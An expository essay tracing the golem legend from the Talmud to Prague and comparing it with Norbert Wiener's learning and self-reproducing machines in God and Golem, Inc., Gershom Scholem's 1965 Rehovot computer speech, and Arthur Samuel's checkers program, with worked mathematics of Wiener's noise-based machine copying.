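# The Golem and the Computer in Norbert Wiener and Gershom Scholem, 1964–1965

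## The golem legend, cybernetics and the two texts

In Jewish tradition, a golem is a figure of earth or clay that a pious or learned person brings to life through letters and divine names. In the best-known legend, Rabbi Judah Loew ben Bezalel (died 1609), known as the Maharal, makes a golem in Prague. In the mid-1960s, two scholars compared the golem to the computer. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about machines that learn and machines that copy themselves in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, proposed the name Golem Aleph, "golem number one", for a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, and explained the name in a speech at the computer's dedication in June 1965.

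Wiener and Scholem both wrote about a made thing that acts by itself, and about the people who make it. The golem legend they drew on is old, but different people added most of what a modern reader expects late in its history, including the golem's work as a household servant, its rampage and its defense of the ghetto.

### From the Talmud to Prague

The word *golem* occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139, where the speaker says that God's eyes saw *golmi*, which translators render as "my unformed substance" or "my embryo". According to Gelbin (2021) in *The Golem*, rabbinic commentators applied the word to Adam before he received a soul.

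The first story of a man-made man is in the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and lore, in the tractate Sanhedrin (65b). The passage does not use the word golem. Rava, a Babylonian sage of the fourth century, holds that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and that only sin separates them from God. He then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. Zeira concludes, "You were created by one of our colleagues" (translation from the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings*, 2025), and orders the man back to dust. Two other sages, Hanina and Oshaya, study the "Book of Creation" every Sabbath eve and so obtain a calf, one third grown, which they eat.

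The story of Rava's artificial man is twenty-three words long in Aramaic, by the count in The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, and does not explain why Rava made the man or why Zeira destroyed him. In *The Golem in Berlin*, the historian of Judaism Peter Schäfer reads the passage as mockery of human dreams of omnipotence, because the man cannot talk and the next attempt produces only a meal. *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* finds no open condemnation of Rava, a reading that stays closer to the wording. Zeira recognizes the man as artificial by his muteness, and most later golems are mute too.

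The Book of Creation (*Sefer Yetzirah*) gave later golem-makers a method. Schäfer places its composition after the Talmudic story, so Hanina and Oshaya may not have studied the text that survives. The book's anonymous author traced everything in creation to thirty-two elements: the first ten numbers and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Sefaria's *The Golem*, an online selection of sources, prints the Talmudic passage beside one from the book in which God engraves, carves, weighs, transmutes and combines the letters, and with them forms the soul of everything that exists or will exist. If God created by combining letters, someone who knows the right combinations can do the same. Schäfer writes in *Golem Variations* that such a person could make a world, or just a single human being.

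Medieval readers took that as instruction, though not for any practical purpose. Early in the twelfth century, Judah ben Barzillai appended legends to his commentary on the book. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the sages in these legends gain the power to create living things only after profound study, and only for contemplation. When they want to eat the calf they have created, they forget all they have learned. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries the Hasidei Ashkenaz, circles of Jewish pietists in the Rhineland, turned the creation of a living figure into a ritual. Schäfer explains that they shaped a figure from soil nobody had worked and recited permutations of letters over it from long tables. If they kept the correct order, the figure was supposed to rise from the ground. They then recited the permutations backwards to return it to the earth. The figure did no work in between,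 and Scholem argued in his own scholarship that the ritual served the mystic's inner experience. Gelbin points out that people first began to call the silent clay man a golem in this medieval, German-speaking setting.

The golem first appears as both a servant and a danger in a Christian source, a letter by the German poet Christoph Arnold that the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil published in 1674. The letter is about a Polish rabbi, Elias, whom scholars now identify as Eliyahu of Chelm. Arnold claimed that Jews made clay men to do their housework. An amulet with the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", kept the golem alive. It began very small and grew daily until it was stronger than its makers, who then removed the first letter, leaving *met*, the word for death. Rabbi Elias waited until his golem was so tall that he could hardly reach the amulet, and when he finally stopped it, it fell over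 and crushed him. Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi in Altona, told a milder version in which the golem only slaps its maker. Jakob Grimm printed Arnold's tale in 1808, and German Romantic writers took it up from his version.

In Arnold's account, the golem kills its maker by its weight, not by rebelling. The maker knew how to stop it but waited too long.

Rabbi Loew entered the story later still. Leiman (2004), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, found no trace of a golem in Rabbi Loew's voluminous writings, in his epitaph or in the chronicle of his contemporary David Gans. Yedidiah Weil, an eighteenth-century Talmudist who was born in Prague and lived there for many years, left Rabbi Loew's golem out of his list of famous golems. Leiman dated the first printed reference to 1837, but Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, have since traced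 it to an 1834 comic adventure novel by Seligmann Kohn. People may have told the story aloud for some decades before that. Leiman thinks it probably goes back to the second half of the eighteenth century, which is still more than a century after the rabbi's death.

Nobody knows why the legend became attached to him. Lüdicke (2016), in *Legendary Prague*, suggests that Emperor Rudolf II's Prague, with its alchemists and cabinet of curiosities, was an ideal setting for it.

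In Prague the story acquired its Sabbath plot. The rabbi makes a man of clay to chop wood, fetch water and sweep, and animates it with a slip of paper bearing the name of God. Every week he removes the slip before the Sabbath so that the golem rests too. One Friday he forgets, and the golem goes into a frenzy. When the rabbi removes the name, the golem collapses into clay, which is said to lie in the attic of Prague's Old New Synagogue. A version published in 1847 by the physician Leopold Weisel remained the standard one for about sixty years, according to the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, an account of Dekel and Gurley's research. Gurley reads the early Prague tales as warnings about a man with too much authority who does something forbidden with God's name. That reading puts the fault in the maker, and the plot supports it, since the golem runs wild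 only after the rabbi forgets to remove the slip.

Scholem told this Sabbath version at Rehovot. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* recounts that in his telling the golem also grows as it rages. This trait goes back to Arnold's letter.

### Rosenberg, Bloch and the defender of the ghetto

The story of a golem that protects Jews from their enemies became famous mostly through Yudl Rosenberg, an Orthodox rabbi in Warsaw. In the preface to his *The Golem and the Wondrous Deeds of the Maharal of Prague* (1909), Rosenberg told readers that Rabbi Loew's son-in-law, Isaac Katz, had written down the stories and that they had lain hidden for some three hundred years in the great library of Metz. He also printed a bill of sale in which Chaim Scharfstein of Metz offered a second manuscript, by Rabbi Loew himself, for 800 crowns.

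Rosenberg had made it up. Nobody else ever reported seeing the library or, it seems, buying anything from Scharfstein. Leiman lists further errors: the book has Rabbi Loew dispute with a Cardinal Johann Sylvester of Prague, who never existed, and puts Rudolf II on the throne in 1573, when his predecessor still reigned. According to the National Library of Israel's *Elementary, My Dear Golem* (2017), a reader named Emanuel Eckstein exposed the book in a sixteen-page booklet about six months after it appeared. Scholem was among the scholars who later added to the case against it, and in a review from the 1920s he described the Metz library as one that never was and was never created.

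Leviant (2008), in *Golem Revival*, argues that Rosenberg disguised his authorship because his community regarded fiction as frivolous and because a book by the Maharal's own son-in-law would sell better than one by an unknown Warsaw rabbi. Leiman is more lenient. A volume for Rosenberg's seventieth birthday lists the golem book under folk literature, and Rosenberg must have written or helped to write the biography in it, so he did not keep up the pretence for life. Sources also disagree on the date of the Hebrew original. The Posen Library's *Yudl Rosenberg* gives 1904 and the National Library of Israel gives 1908, but the bill of sale printed in the first edition is dated 1909.

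In Rosenberg's stories, Rabbi Loew creates the golem in 1580 to fight the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes, and ends its life in 1590. The golem, named Yossele, works as the rabbi's assistant in what amounts to detective fiction. People believed the history Rosenberg gave the golem, but he did not invent its role as a defender. *Brave New Golems*, in the Jewish Review of Books, recalls an 1893 satire by the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz in which the golem saves the Jews of Prague from a massacre, but kills so many gentiles that the Jews beg the rabbi to stop it so that some will be left to heat their Sabbath ovens. Leviant's claim that every earlier golem did only domestic chores is therefore too strong.

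Chayim Bloch then reworked Rosenberg's book in German without crediting him. Gelbin dates Bloch's version to 1920, while Brand, in *Notes on some Literary forgeries of Jewish works*, gives 1917. In many translations, the two books spread the Prague golem story across Europe, America and the Middle East as supposed folklore. Their golem is strong, useful and reasonable in a literal-minded way, and The New Atlantis finds in them only a hint of a creature that escapes its master. The popular image of a runaway golem comes from the older servant tales and from films and plays from around 1920.

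### Wiener and cybernetics

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) earned his doctorate at Harvard at eighteen and spent most of his career teaching mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which meant predicting where a plane would be when the shell arrived. That work and his conversations with physiologists led to *Cybernetics* (1948), which named the field. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) followed, discussing how the field might affect society.

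Wiener defined cybernetics as "the study of control and communication in machines and living beings". He took the name from the Greek word for a steersman, and steering illustrates the field's central idea, feedback, which means correcting an action while it is under way by comparing its results with the goal. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on if the room is colder than the setting, keeps measuring the temperature as the room warms, and switches the heating off once the room reaches the setting. A heater on a plain timer has no feedback, so it runs for its set time however hot the room gets. A person reaching for a cup also uses feedback, since the eye keeps track of the distance that remains. If the correction comes too late or is too strong, the system overshoots repeatedly and starts to swing back and forth. Feedback lets an engineer describe a thermostat as having a goal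 without assuming that it has a mind, and the same mathematics applies to the machine and the arm.

*God and Golem, Inc.* takes up three subjects where Wiener thought science meets religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the relations between machines and people. The third, he wrote, concerns moral traps that his own generation was likely to fall into, and it is closely connected with old legends about magic. He listed, with some sarcasm, the taboos of respectable thinkers, including the one against mentioning living beings and machines together, and said that a scientist should seriously try out forbidden opinions, even if he ends up rejecting them. He offered limited analogies between religion and engineering rather than a theology, and admitted that he would have to distort the religious side somewhat to fit it into his framework.

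*God and Golem, Inc.* grew out of talks Wiener gave at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar he led that summer at Royaumont, near Paris. He then completely rewrote and rearranged the material. In the preface, which he signed at Sandwich, New Hampshire, on 30 August 1963, he noted that unemployment from automation was no longer a conjecture. The M.I.T. Press published the book in 1964. Wiener died in Stockholm that March, and the following year the book won the National Book Award in the category of science, philosophy and religion.

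### Scholem and the Rehovot address

Gershom Scholem (1897–1982), by contrast, came to the golem as a historian of Jewish mysticism. Born in Berlin, he emigrated to Jerusalem in 1923 and taught at the Hebrew University, where he made the Kabbalah, the main tradition of Jewish mysticism, a subject of historical research. His long essay "The Idea of the Golem" appeared in English in 1965, the year of the dedication, and Schäfer reports that scholars still respect his work on the legend. Scholem also made up a humorous German rhyme that swaps the first letters of "Scholem" and "Golem".

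Scholem's speech at the Weizmann Institute on 17 June 1965 shows him as both scholar and joker. It is a ceremonial address of ten printed pages, whereas Wiener's text is a book. *Commentary*, an American Jewish monthly, published the speech in January 1966. A German version, *Der Golem von Prag und der Golem von Rehovot*, appeared in 1970 in the second volume of Scholem's collected essays, *Judaica*, and the English text was included in his book *The Messianic Idea in Judaism* in 1971. Later writers have sometimes confused this sequence. Lilla's *Ignorance and Bliss* dates the speech to 1969, three years after *Commentary* printed it.

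## How Wiener's learning machine works and why it can beat its maker

Wiener first discusses machines that learn in *God and Golem, Inc.* He defines learning without reference to consciousness, so the definition fits machines as well as animals. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and it learns if it adjusts that rule to perform better by a given criterion. His main example is a machine that plays games, because a game has fixed rules and an obvious criterion, winning.

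Some games, such as tic-tac-toe, leave nothing to learn because the best policy is fully known, and a player who follows it never loses. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to find such a policy in principle, by reasoning backwards from the last move and assuming that each side always makes its best reply. Checkers had far too many possible lines of play for this method. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener used as his evidence, estimated in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that following every line would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves. At three choices every billionth of a second, that would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries.

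Wiener also doubted that perfect play is the best policy against an imperfect opponent. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he gave the example of Admiral Nelson, who could be bold because he knew from past battles how inexperienced his enemies were at sea. If Nelson had assumed a perfect enemy, he would have fought a long and indecisive war. Human players likewise rely on rules of thumb and the record of earlier games, as does Wiener's machine.

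### From legal moves to learned weights

At each turn the machine lists the moves that the rules allow. It then measures each move on several features that experienced players care about. Wiener names three: command, which is control over squares of the board; mobility, which is freedom to move; and the number of pieces. The machine multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results:

figure of merit = (weight × command) + (weight × mobility) + (weight × pieces)

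The machine plays the move with the highest figure of merit. The simplest way to combine the features is to add them, but Wiener allowed for more complicated ways.

The weights are somewhat arbitrary. Wiener remarks that the ratio of command to mobility to pieces might be 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. He does not work through a case, but a small invented one shows how much the ratio matters. Suppose the machine can make only two moves, A and B, with these measurements:

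| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Merit at 9:4:4 | Merit at 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 18 + 12 + 4 = 34 | 20 + 9 + 2 = 31 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 27 + 4 + 0 = 31 | 30 + 3 + 0 = 33 |

With the weights 9:4:4 the machine plays A, and with 10:3:2 it plays B, although the board is the same.

A machine whose weights never change does not learn. Wiener compared playing against one to correspondence chess, in which the players know each other only through the moves they send by mail. A skilled player still soon forms a picture of the opponent as hasty or careful, subtle or easily fooled. A machine with fixed weights would seem to have a rigid chess personality, and a trick that beat it once would beat it every time.

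The machine learns by keeping a record of its games. From time to time it stops playing and uses the record to judge the weights instead of the moves. In the mathematical account in the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1961) gives each finished game a value: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and perhaps something in between for a draw. The machine then looks for the weights that bring the combined features as close as possible to those values, which amounts to fitting a regression. If command was high mainly in games the machine won, the weight on command goes up. The ratio might then shift from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2, and the machine that used to play A would play B. A trap prepared for A would no longer work. The record also contains the opponent's successes, so the machine takes on part of the opponent's way of playing.

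The idea came from Wiener's wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. Each prediction used a plane's most recent movements, but choosing the right prediction method required statistics from many earlier flights. The game-playing machine likewise uses the current board to choose a move and a much longer record of past games to choose the weights.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel pursued machine learning in his spare time. He had a checkers program running in 1952, completed the first learning version in 1955 and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. The 1959 paper describes experiments on a later IBM computer, the 704.

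Samuel's program looked ahead, a technique that Wiener leaves out of his account in *God and Golem, Inc.*, although he had described it for chess in a note to *Cybernetics*. The program usually followed each line of play for at least three moves, went further when a capture was pending, and stopped at twenty. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines using a weighted sum like Wiener's figure of merit, then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose whatever was worst for the machine. A move took about thirty seconds.

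Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored the positions it met, along with their scores. When a stored position turned up at the end of a three-move search, its score reflected a search three moves deep, so the program in effect saw six moves ahead. Its memory tape came to hold about 53,000 positions, and the program discarded those it seldom used. It learned to open very well and to recognize most won and lost endings many moves in advance. It improved little in the middle of the game, where positions are too varied to store, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

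The other method, which he called generalization, is the one that resembles Wiener's learning machine. The program kept a list of 38 features and used 16 of them at a time. It played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after every move. To do this, Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current position. If the new score was higher, Alpha had undervalued the earlier position, and the features that had counted in that position's favor needed more weight. The program moved features that stayed unimportant to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced them with others.

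Wiener's description simplifies how Samuel's program learned. Wiener has the machine revise its weights by looking back over won and lost games, but Samuel's program made most of its revisions during play, before the result was known. The result determined whether Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too many games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from settings that had stopped improving.

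In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It played extremely poorly at first. Some fairly good amateurs who played it between the fifteenth and twenty-first games called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. But Alpha lost five of its last seven games against Beta. These scores are a poor measure of strength because Beta inherited Alpha's improvements and became harder to beat. Samuel then changed the program to make its learning steadier. In the first 28 games of a new series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting new weights during some of the tests.

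Wiener wrote that the program beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period, after a day or so of working in. Samuel wrote in his own summary that a computer can learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours, both in his 1960 article and in the second edition of *Cybernetics*. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* also reports that the program began beating Samuel early on.

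The rest of the story comes from Wiener, who added that Samuel, by his own statement, was no expert, and that with some instruction and practice Samuel could beat the machine again. Wiener repeated this in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report published in February 1964. Samuel's paper contains no tally of games between him and his program, so it doesn't show how long the machine stayed ahead. Wiener's argument required only that a maker had lost to his own machine at a game he was trying to win, and the evidence for that is good.

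### The game between creator and creature

Wiener thought the learning machine bore on an old religious problem. The Devil plays a game against God for Job's soul in the Book of Job, and for the souls of mankind in *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's epic about Satan's revolt and the fall of man. Orthodox Jews and Christians hold that God created the Devil, since otherwise there would be two independent powers in the world, one good and one evil. So the Devil's power to act seems to come entirely from his opponent. Wiener asked whether a creator can play a significant game against his own creature.

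If God is all-powerful and all-knowing, his conflict with the Devil does not seem real, because the Devil is bound to lose. Only a fool would play such a game, yet tradition makes the Devil a master of subtlety. Wiener also thought the war in heaven did not fit an all-powerful God. He argued that a ruler who has to put down rebel angels with thunderbolts is very strong but not omnipotent, and that the battle might have gone the other way. He concluded that the conflict is real only if God is less than absolutely omnipotent and may lose.

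Wiener had prepared for this conclusion in his opening chapter, where he discussed the scoffer's question whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Either answer seems to limit God's power. Wiener compared the puzzle to dividing infinity by infinity, which has no fixed value. If *x* and *y* both grow without limit, the ratio *x*/*y* tends to 1 when *y* equals *x*, but to 0 when *y* equals *x*². He thought words like "omnipotence" and "omniscience" express reverence by loosely asserting very great power and knowledge, and that treating them as exact terms leads to contradictions.

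Wiener had a case in checkers whose facts nobody disputes. Samuel wrote the program and supplied its list of features, and he still lost to it. An inventor who builds a game-playing machine is a limited creator, so a limited creator can play a real game with his own creature.

The machine's ability to beat its human maker settles nothing about an unlimited maker. Wiener says that an omniscient being would find checkers as trivial as tic-tac-toe, and such a being would also know in advance every weight the machine would learn. The comparison between the human maker and God works only for readers who already accept his case against absolute omnipotence. Job is also an awkward example for him. Satan acts within limits that God sets, and the dispute is over how Job will behave, so God's strength is hardly at issue. The contest would be empty if God knew the outcome beforehand, so Wiener needs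 to give up omniscience at least as much as omnipotence.

### Built in, but not foreseen

Wiener granted that, in one sense, the designer put all of the machine's intelligence into it, but he argued that the designer need not have foreseen all its new habits. He cited Samuel's defeats by his own machine as proof. If Samuel had foreseen its new habits, he should have had no trouble winning.

That argument is too quick, because a person can know exactly how a machine chooses its moves and still lose to it by being unable to do the calculations in time. Samuel noted that his program played a fairly interesting game even without learning. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already observed that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program. Losing shows that the designer did not foresee particular moves, but not that learning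 had given the machine habits that nobody planned.

Samuel's results give better evidence of that. He began the first series with an arbitrary choice of features, all weighted equally, because he did not know the right weights. Over 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. In the second series, after 13 or 14 games, the program corrected many features that had started with the wrong sign. It had been counting drawbacks as advantages, or the reverse. Samuel could not have foreseen those corrections, or he would have set the signs correctly at the start.

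Samuel wrote the list of features and the procedure for changing their weights. He wanted the program to invent features too, but knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. In September 1960 he answered Wiener in *Science* that nothing comes out of a machine "which has not been put in", a remark that Today in Science History reprints. This is a fair description of the list and the procedure, but Samuel could write both without knowing what weights they would produce.

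Wiener went further and wrote that the machine's way of learning was no different in principle from that of a person learning checkers. This claim is harder to accept, because Samuel described his program as designed to learn only certain specific things and contrasted it with the general-purpose learning machines that other researchers hoped to build from randomly connected networks. He also admitted that he had been unable to define some of the concepts checkers experts seem to use. A person learning the game can pick up such concepts without a list. Wiener replied to such objections that human players, too, can choose only among the policies their intelligence and imagination suggest to them. That is true, but it shows only that people and the machine both have limits, not that they learn in the same way.

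### Why learning needs a clear criterion

Wiener thought that learning machines could take over many kinds of work besides games, provided there was a clear and objective test of how well the work had gone. In checkers, it is clear who has won even when it is very unclear how to win. His counterexample is the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves, the mallets are flamingoes, the arches are soldiers who wander about the field, and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Winning has no meaning in such a game, so no player, human or machine, can learn a successful policy.

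Samuel set similar conditions for practical reasons. The activity must have a definite goal and at least one intermediate measure that the programmer knows to be good or bad. In checkers, the goal is to leave the opponent unable to move, and the intermediate measure is having more pieces. Samuel did not let the program change the term for pieces, because that term defined its task. If a programmer reversed the term's sign, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them.

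A footnote in the paper describes a subtler failure. Alpha learned by trying to make its score for the present position match the score it would reach some moves later. A program could pass that test perfectly by counting the squares on the board, since the number never changes, but it would learn nothing about checkers. The compulsory term for pieces prevented this. Both of Samuel's examples have a perfectly clear criterion, but the criterion also has to be the one the maker really wants. This problem became central to Wiener's warnings about automation.

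### How the forecasts turned out

Wiener thought that Samuel's program might begin to approach master level with a little more study of the end game, which was a weak point. After 28 games, the version that learned by generalization still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner. Wiener attributed this weakness to checkers machines mostly using the same strategy from start to finish, although on a nearly empty board a player needs to get into position before attacking.

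The rest of the forecast was too hopeful. In 1962 the program won a widely publicized game against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work left the false impression that checkers was a "solved" game, and researchers largely neglected it for more than 25 years. *Arthur Lee Samuel*, an online biography, points out that Nealey was not yet a master, and that in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against two world-class players, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported great improvement but conceded that the program still could not outplay masters. Computers eventually mastered checkers, which Rare Pike's *Checkers and Computers* describes as the first non-trivial game that anyone has completely solved, so people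 now have the full theory that Wiener said only an omniscient being possessed in his day.

In 1960 Wiener reported that some of his friends expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a prediction himself because he was no chess expert. He repeated their estimate in *God and Golem, Inc.*, along with their view that chess would then cease to interest human players. In the 1964 interview he said that machines would come to beat people at chess as they had at checkers, but he gave no date. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* recounts that Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That was well after the friends' 25 years had passed, although beating the world champion is a much harder test than reaching master class. The friends were wrong about the loss of interest, since many people still play chess.

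Wiener correctly expected Go to remain a challenge for the builders of game-playing machines after machines had mastered chess. Google's AlphaGo beat the South Korean professional Lee Se-dol four games to one in 2016, nineteen years after a computer beat Kasparov at chess. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) noted AlphaGo's win in connection with a conference on Wiener's work.

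## How Wiener's machine copies itself

A learning machine changes during its working life. Wiener thought that a species also learns, over many generations, through natural selection. Offspring resemble their parents but differ in small ways that they can pass on. Most of these differences make survival less likely, but a few make it more likely. This slower kind of learning depends on reproduction, so Wiener took up the reproduction of machines in chapters III and IV of *God and Golem, Inc.* He concluded that a machine can make another machine in its own image, and that the copy can serve as the original for further copies.

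Wiener offered his answer as an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by giving one example, however clumsy or untypical. He described one method by which machines can reproduce, and said that other methods exist and that living things certainly do not use this one. In the book, he paraphrased the mathematics for general readers and warned that they might prefer to skip the paraphrase. The mathematics itself is in chapter IX of the second edition of *Cybernetics*. Many of the formulas had already appeared in *A Theory of Nonlinear Systems* (Bose, 1956), a report based on Bose's doctoral thesis at MIT.

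### What counts as an image of a machine

In Greek myth, Pygmalion carves a statue of his ideal woman, Galatea, and the gods bring her to life. Wiener called the statue a pictorial image, because it only looked like the woman Pygmalion had in mind. The living Galatea was an operative image, a copy that does what the original does, whether or not the two look alike. Sometimes copying the shape is enough to make an operative image. A lathe that traces a model gunstock turns out a usable gunstock, because a gunstock has a very simple purpose. In a printed circuit, a pattern in metallic ink can function as the circuit it depicts. By this measure, Rava's man in the Talmud, who could go to Rabbi Zeira but could not answer him, was only a partial operative image of a human being.

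As in his definition of learning, Wiener treated a machine as a device that converts incoming messages into outgoing ones, rather than as a source of power. Engineers call such a device a transducer. A message here is a sequence of quantities, such as the changing voltage on a wire. The output at any moment depends on the input up to that moment, and delaying the input by an hour delays the output by an hour. Two transducers that give the same output for every input are operative images of each other, even if their internal structures have nothing in common. To copy a machine in this sense, an engineer must find out how it responds to every possible input and then make another device respond the same way.

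### Noise as a test signal

Engineers already knew how to do this for linear circuits, in which the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each. They feed in a pure oscillation, compare the size and timing of the output with those of the input, and repeat this at every frequency. The results describe the circuit completely. The method fails for nonlinear circuits. A device that squares its input turns 1 into 1 and 2 into 4, but turns their sum, 3, into 9 rather than 5.

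Wiener used random noise as a test signal. An electric current consists of separate electrons that pass at irregular intervals, so even a steady current fluctuates slightly. Engineers call this the shot effect, and by the 1960s they could order shot-effect generators from a catalogue. Wiener considered this noise the ideal test signal because, over a long enough time, it will come close to any given message. A machine's response to noise therefore includes its response to every other input. Since the noise carries as little information as any input can, he regarded the output as a message about the machine.

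This holds only in the long run, because any real test covers common inputs far better than rare ones. Suppose a machine gives no output unless its input rises above five standard deviations, or five times the typical size of the fluctuations. Noise that follows the bell curve gets that high about once in 3.5 million independent readings. An engineer who took ten thousand readings would almost certainly see no output, and would build a copy that never responds.

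### Setting the dials on the copy

Wiener called the unknown machine a black box. An engineer can use its terminals but knows nothing of its internal structure. A white box is a device whose structure the engineer does know, because he built it to a plan. The future copy is a bank of white boxes, each with a dial that controls how much it adds to the total output. The procedure has five steps:

1. Connect one noise generator to the black box and to every white box.
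2. Multiply the output of the black box, moment by moment, by the output of each white box.
3. Average each product over a long time.
4. Set each white box's dial to its own average.
5. Add the white boxes' outputs together.

The sum is the output of the copy. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener added that feedback circuits can set the dials, so nobody has to read a meter and turn a knob. The bank then forms itself into an equivalent of the black box.

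The averages give the right settings only if no white box duplicates the work of another. To arrange this, Wiener began with the past of the input. Let *x*(*t*) be the noise at time *t*. A network of coils, capacitors and resistors produces a series of numbers, the Laguerre coefficients, each of which sums up the past in a different way:

*u*<sub>n</sub>(*t*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *h*<sub>n</sub>(*τ*) *x*(*t* − *τ*) d*τ*

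Here *τ* measures how long ago a piece of input arrived, and the Laguerre function *h*<sub>n</sub> gives it a weight. The weights fade exponentially as *τ* grows. In Bose's version, *h*<sub>1</sub>(*τ*) = *e*<sup>−*τ*/2</sup> and *h*<sub>2</sub>(*τ*) = (1 − *τ*)*e*<sup>−*τ*/2</sup>. So *u*<sub>1</sub> is a running total of recent input, while *u*<sub>2</sub> is the weighted input from the latest unit of time minus the weighted input from everything before it. Further coefficients add finer detail. When the input is noise of the right strength, the coefficients vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

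The white boxes then multiply together polynomials in these coefficients. The polynomials are the normalized Hermite polynomials, which begin:

*H*<sub>0</sub> = 1, *H*<sub>1</sub> = *u*, *H*<sub>2</sub> = (*u*² − 1)/√2, *H*<sub>3</sub> = (*u*³ − 3*u*)/√6

One white box might give out *u*<sub>1</sub>, another *u*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>, and another *u*<sub>3</sub>(*u*<sub>1</sub>² − 1)/√2. If Φ<sub>a</sub> stands for the output of white box *a*, then for a noise input:

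average(Φ<sub>a</sub> × Φ<sub>b</sub>) = 1 if *a* and *b* are the same box, and 0 if they are different

Mathematicians call such a set orthonormal. In his 1958 lectures, *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory*, Wiener built his terms one degree at a time. He took a general second-degree expression, removed whatever overlapped with the constants and the first-degree terms, and rescaled the rest so that its average square was 1. Removing the overlap produces the −1 in *H*<sub>2</sub>, and rescaling produces the √2.

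Now suppose that the output *y* of the black box is a sum of these terms, each with an unknown coefficient *c*:

*y* = *c*<sub>1</sub>Φ<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>Φ<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>3</sub>Φ<sub>3</sub> + …

Multiply both sides by Φ<sub>2</sub> and take the average. Every term on the right becomes 0 except the one with *c*<sub>2</sub>, since the average of Φ<sub>2</sub> times itself is 1. The same works for any white box, so:

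*c*<sub>a</sub> = average(*y* × Φ<sub>a</sub>)

This is the dial setting. Strictly speaking, the average covers all possible noise inputs, which nobody can collect. But by the ergodic theorem, the average over one endless run of this kind of noise equals the average over all possible inputs, with probability 1.

The calculation is close to the regression that Wiener's learning machine uses to set its weights, but the bank of white boxes fits its weighted sum to another machine's output.

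### A squaring machine

The simplest nonlinear case shows how the method works. Suppose the black box gives out *u*², where *u* is a single Laguerre coefficient with variance 1. On the bell curve, the averages of *u*, *u*², *u*³ and *u*⁴ are 0, 1, 0 and 3. Three white boxes are enough:

| Output of white box | Average of *u*² × that output | Dial setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | average of *u*² | 1 |
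| *u* | average of *u*³ | 0 |
| (*u*² − 1)/√2 | average of (*u*⁴ − *u*²)/√2 = (3 − 1)/√2 | √2 |

The copy adds the outputs and gives 1 + √2 × (*u*² − 1)/√2, which equals *u*². The dials on white boxes of higher degree would all be at 0.

More complicated machines need far larger banks. With *s* Laguerre coefficients as inputs and terms up to total degree *d*, the number of terms is (*s* + *d*)!/(*s*! *d*!). Ten inputs need 286 terms up to degree 3 and 3,003 up to degree 5. Bose instead limited the degree of each input separately, so *n* polynomials for each of *s* inputs gave him *n*<sup>s</sup> terms. Ten inputs with four polynomials each would need more than a million. He thought the number of multiplying devices was the main obstacle, and judged the theory to be "of greater theoretical than practical interest" at the time. Wiener admitted that multipliers were expensive but said that expense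 is a different question from possibility, which is a fair reply for an existence proof.

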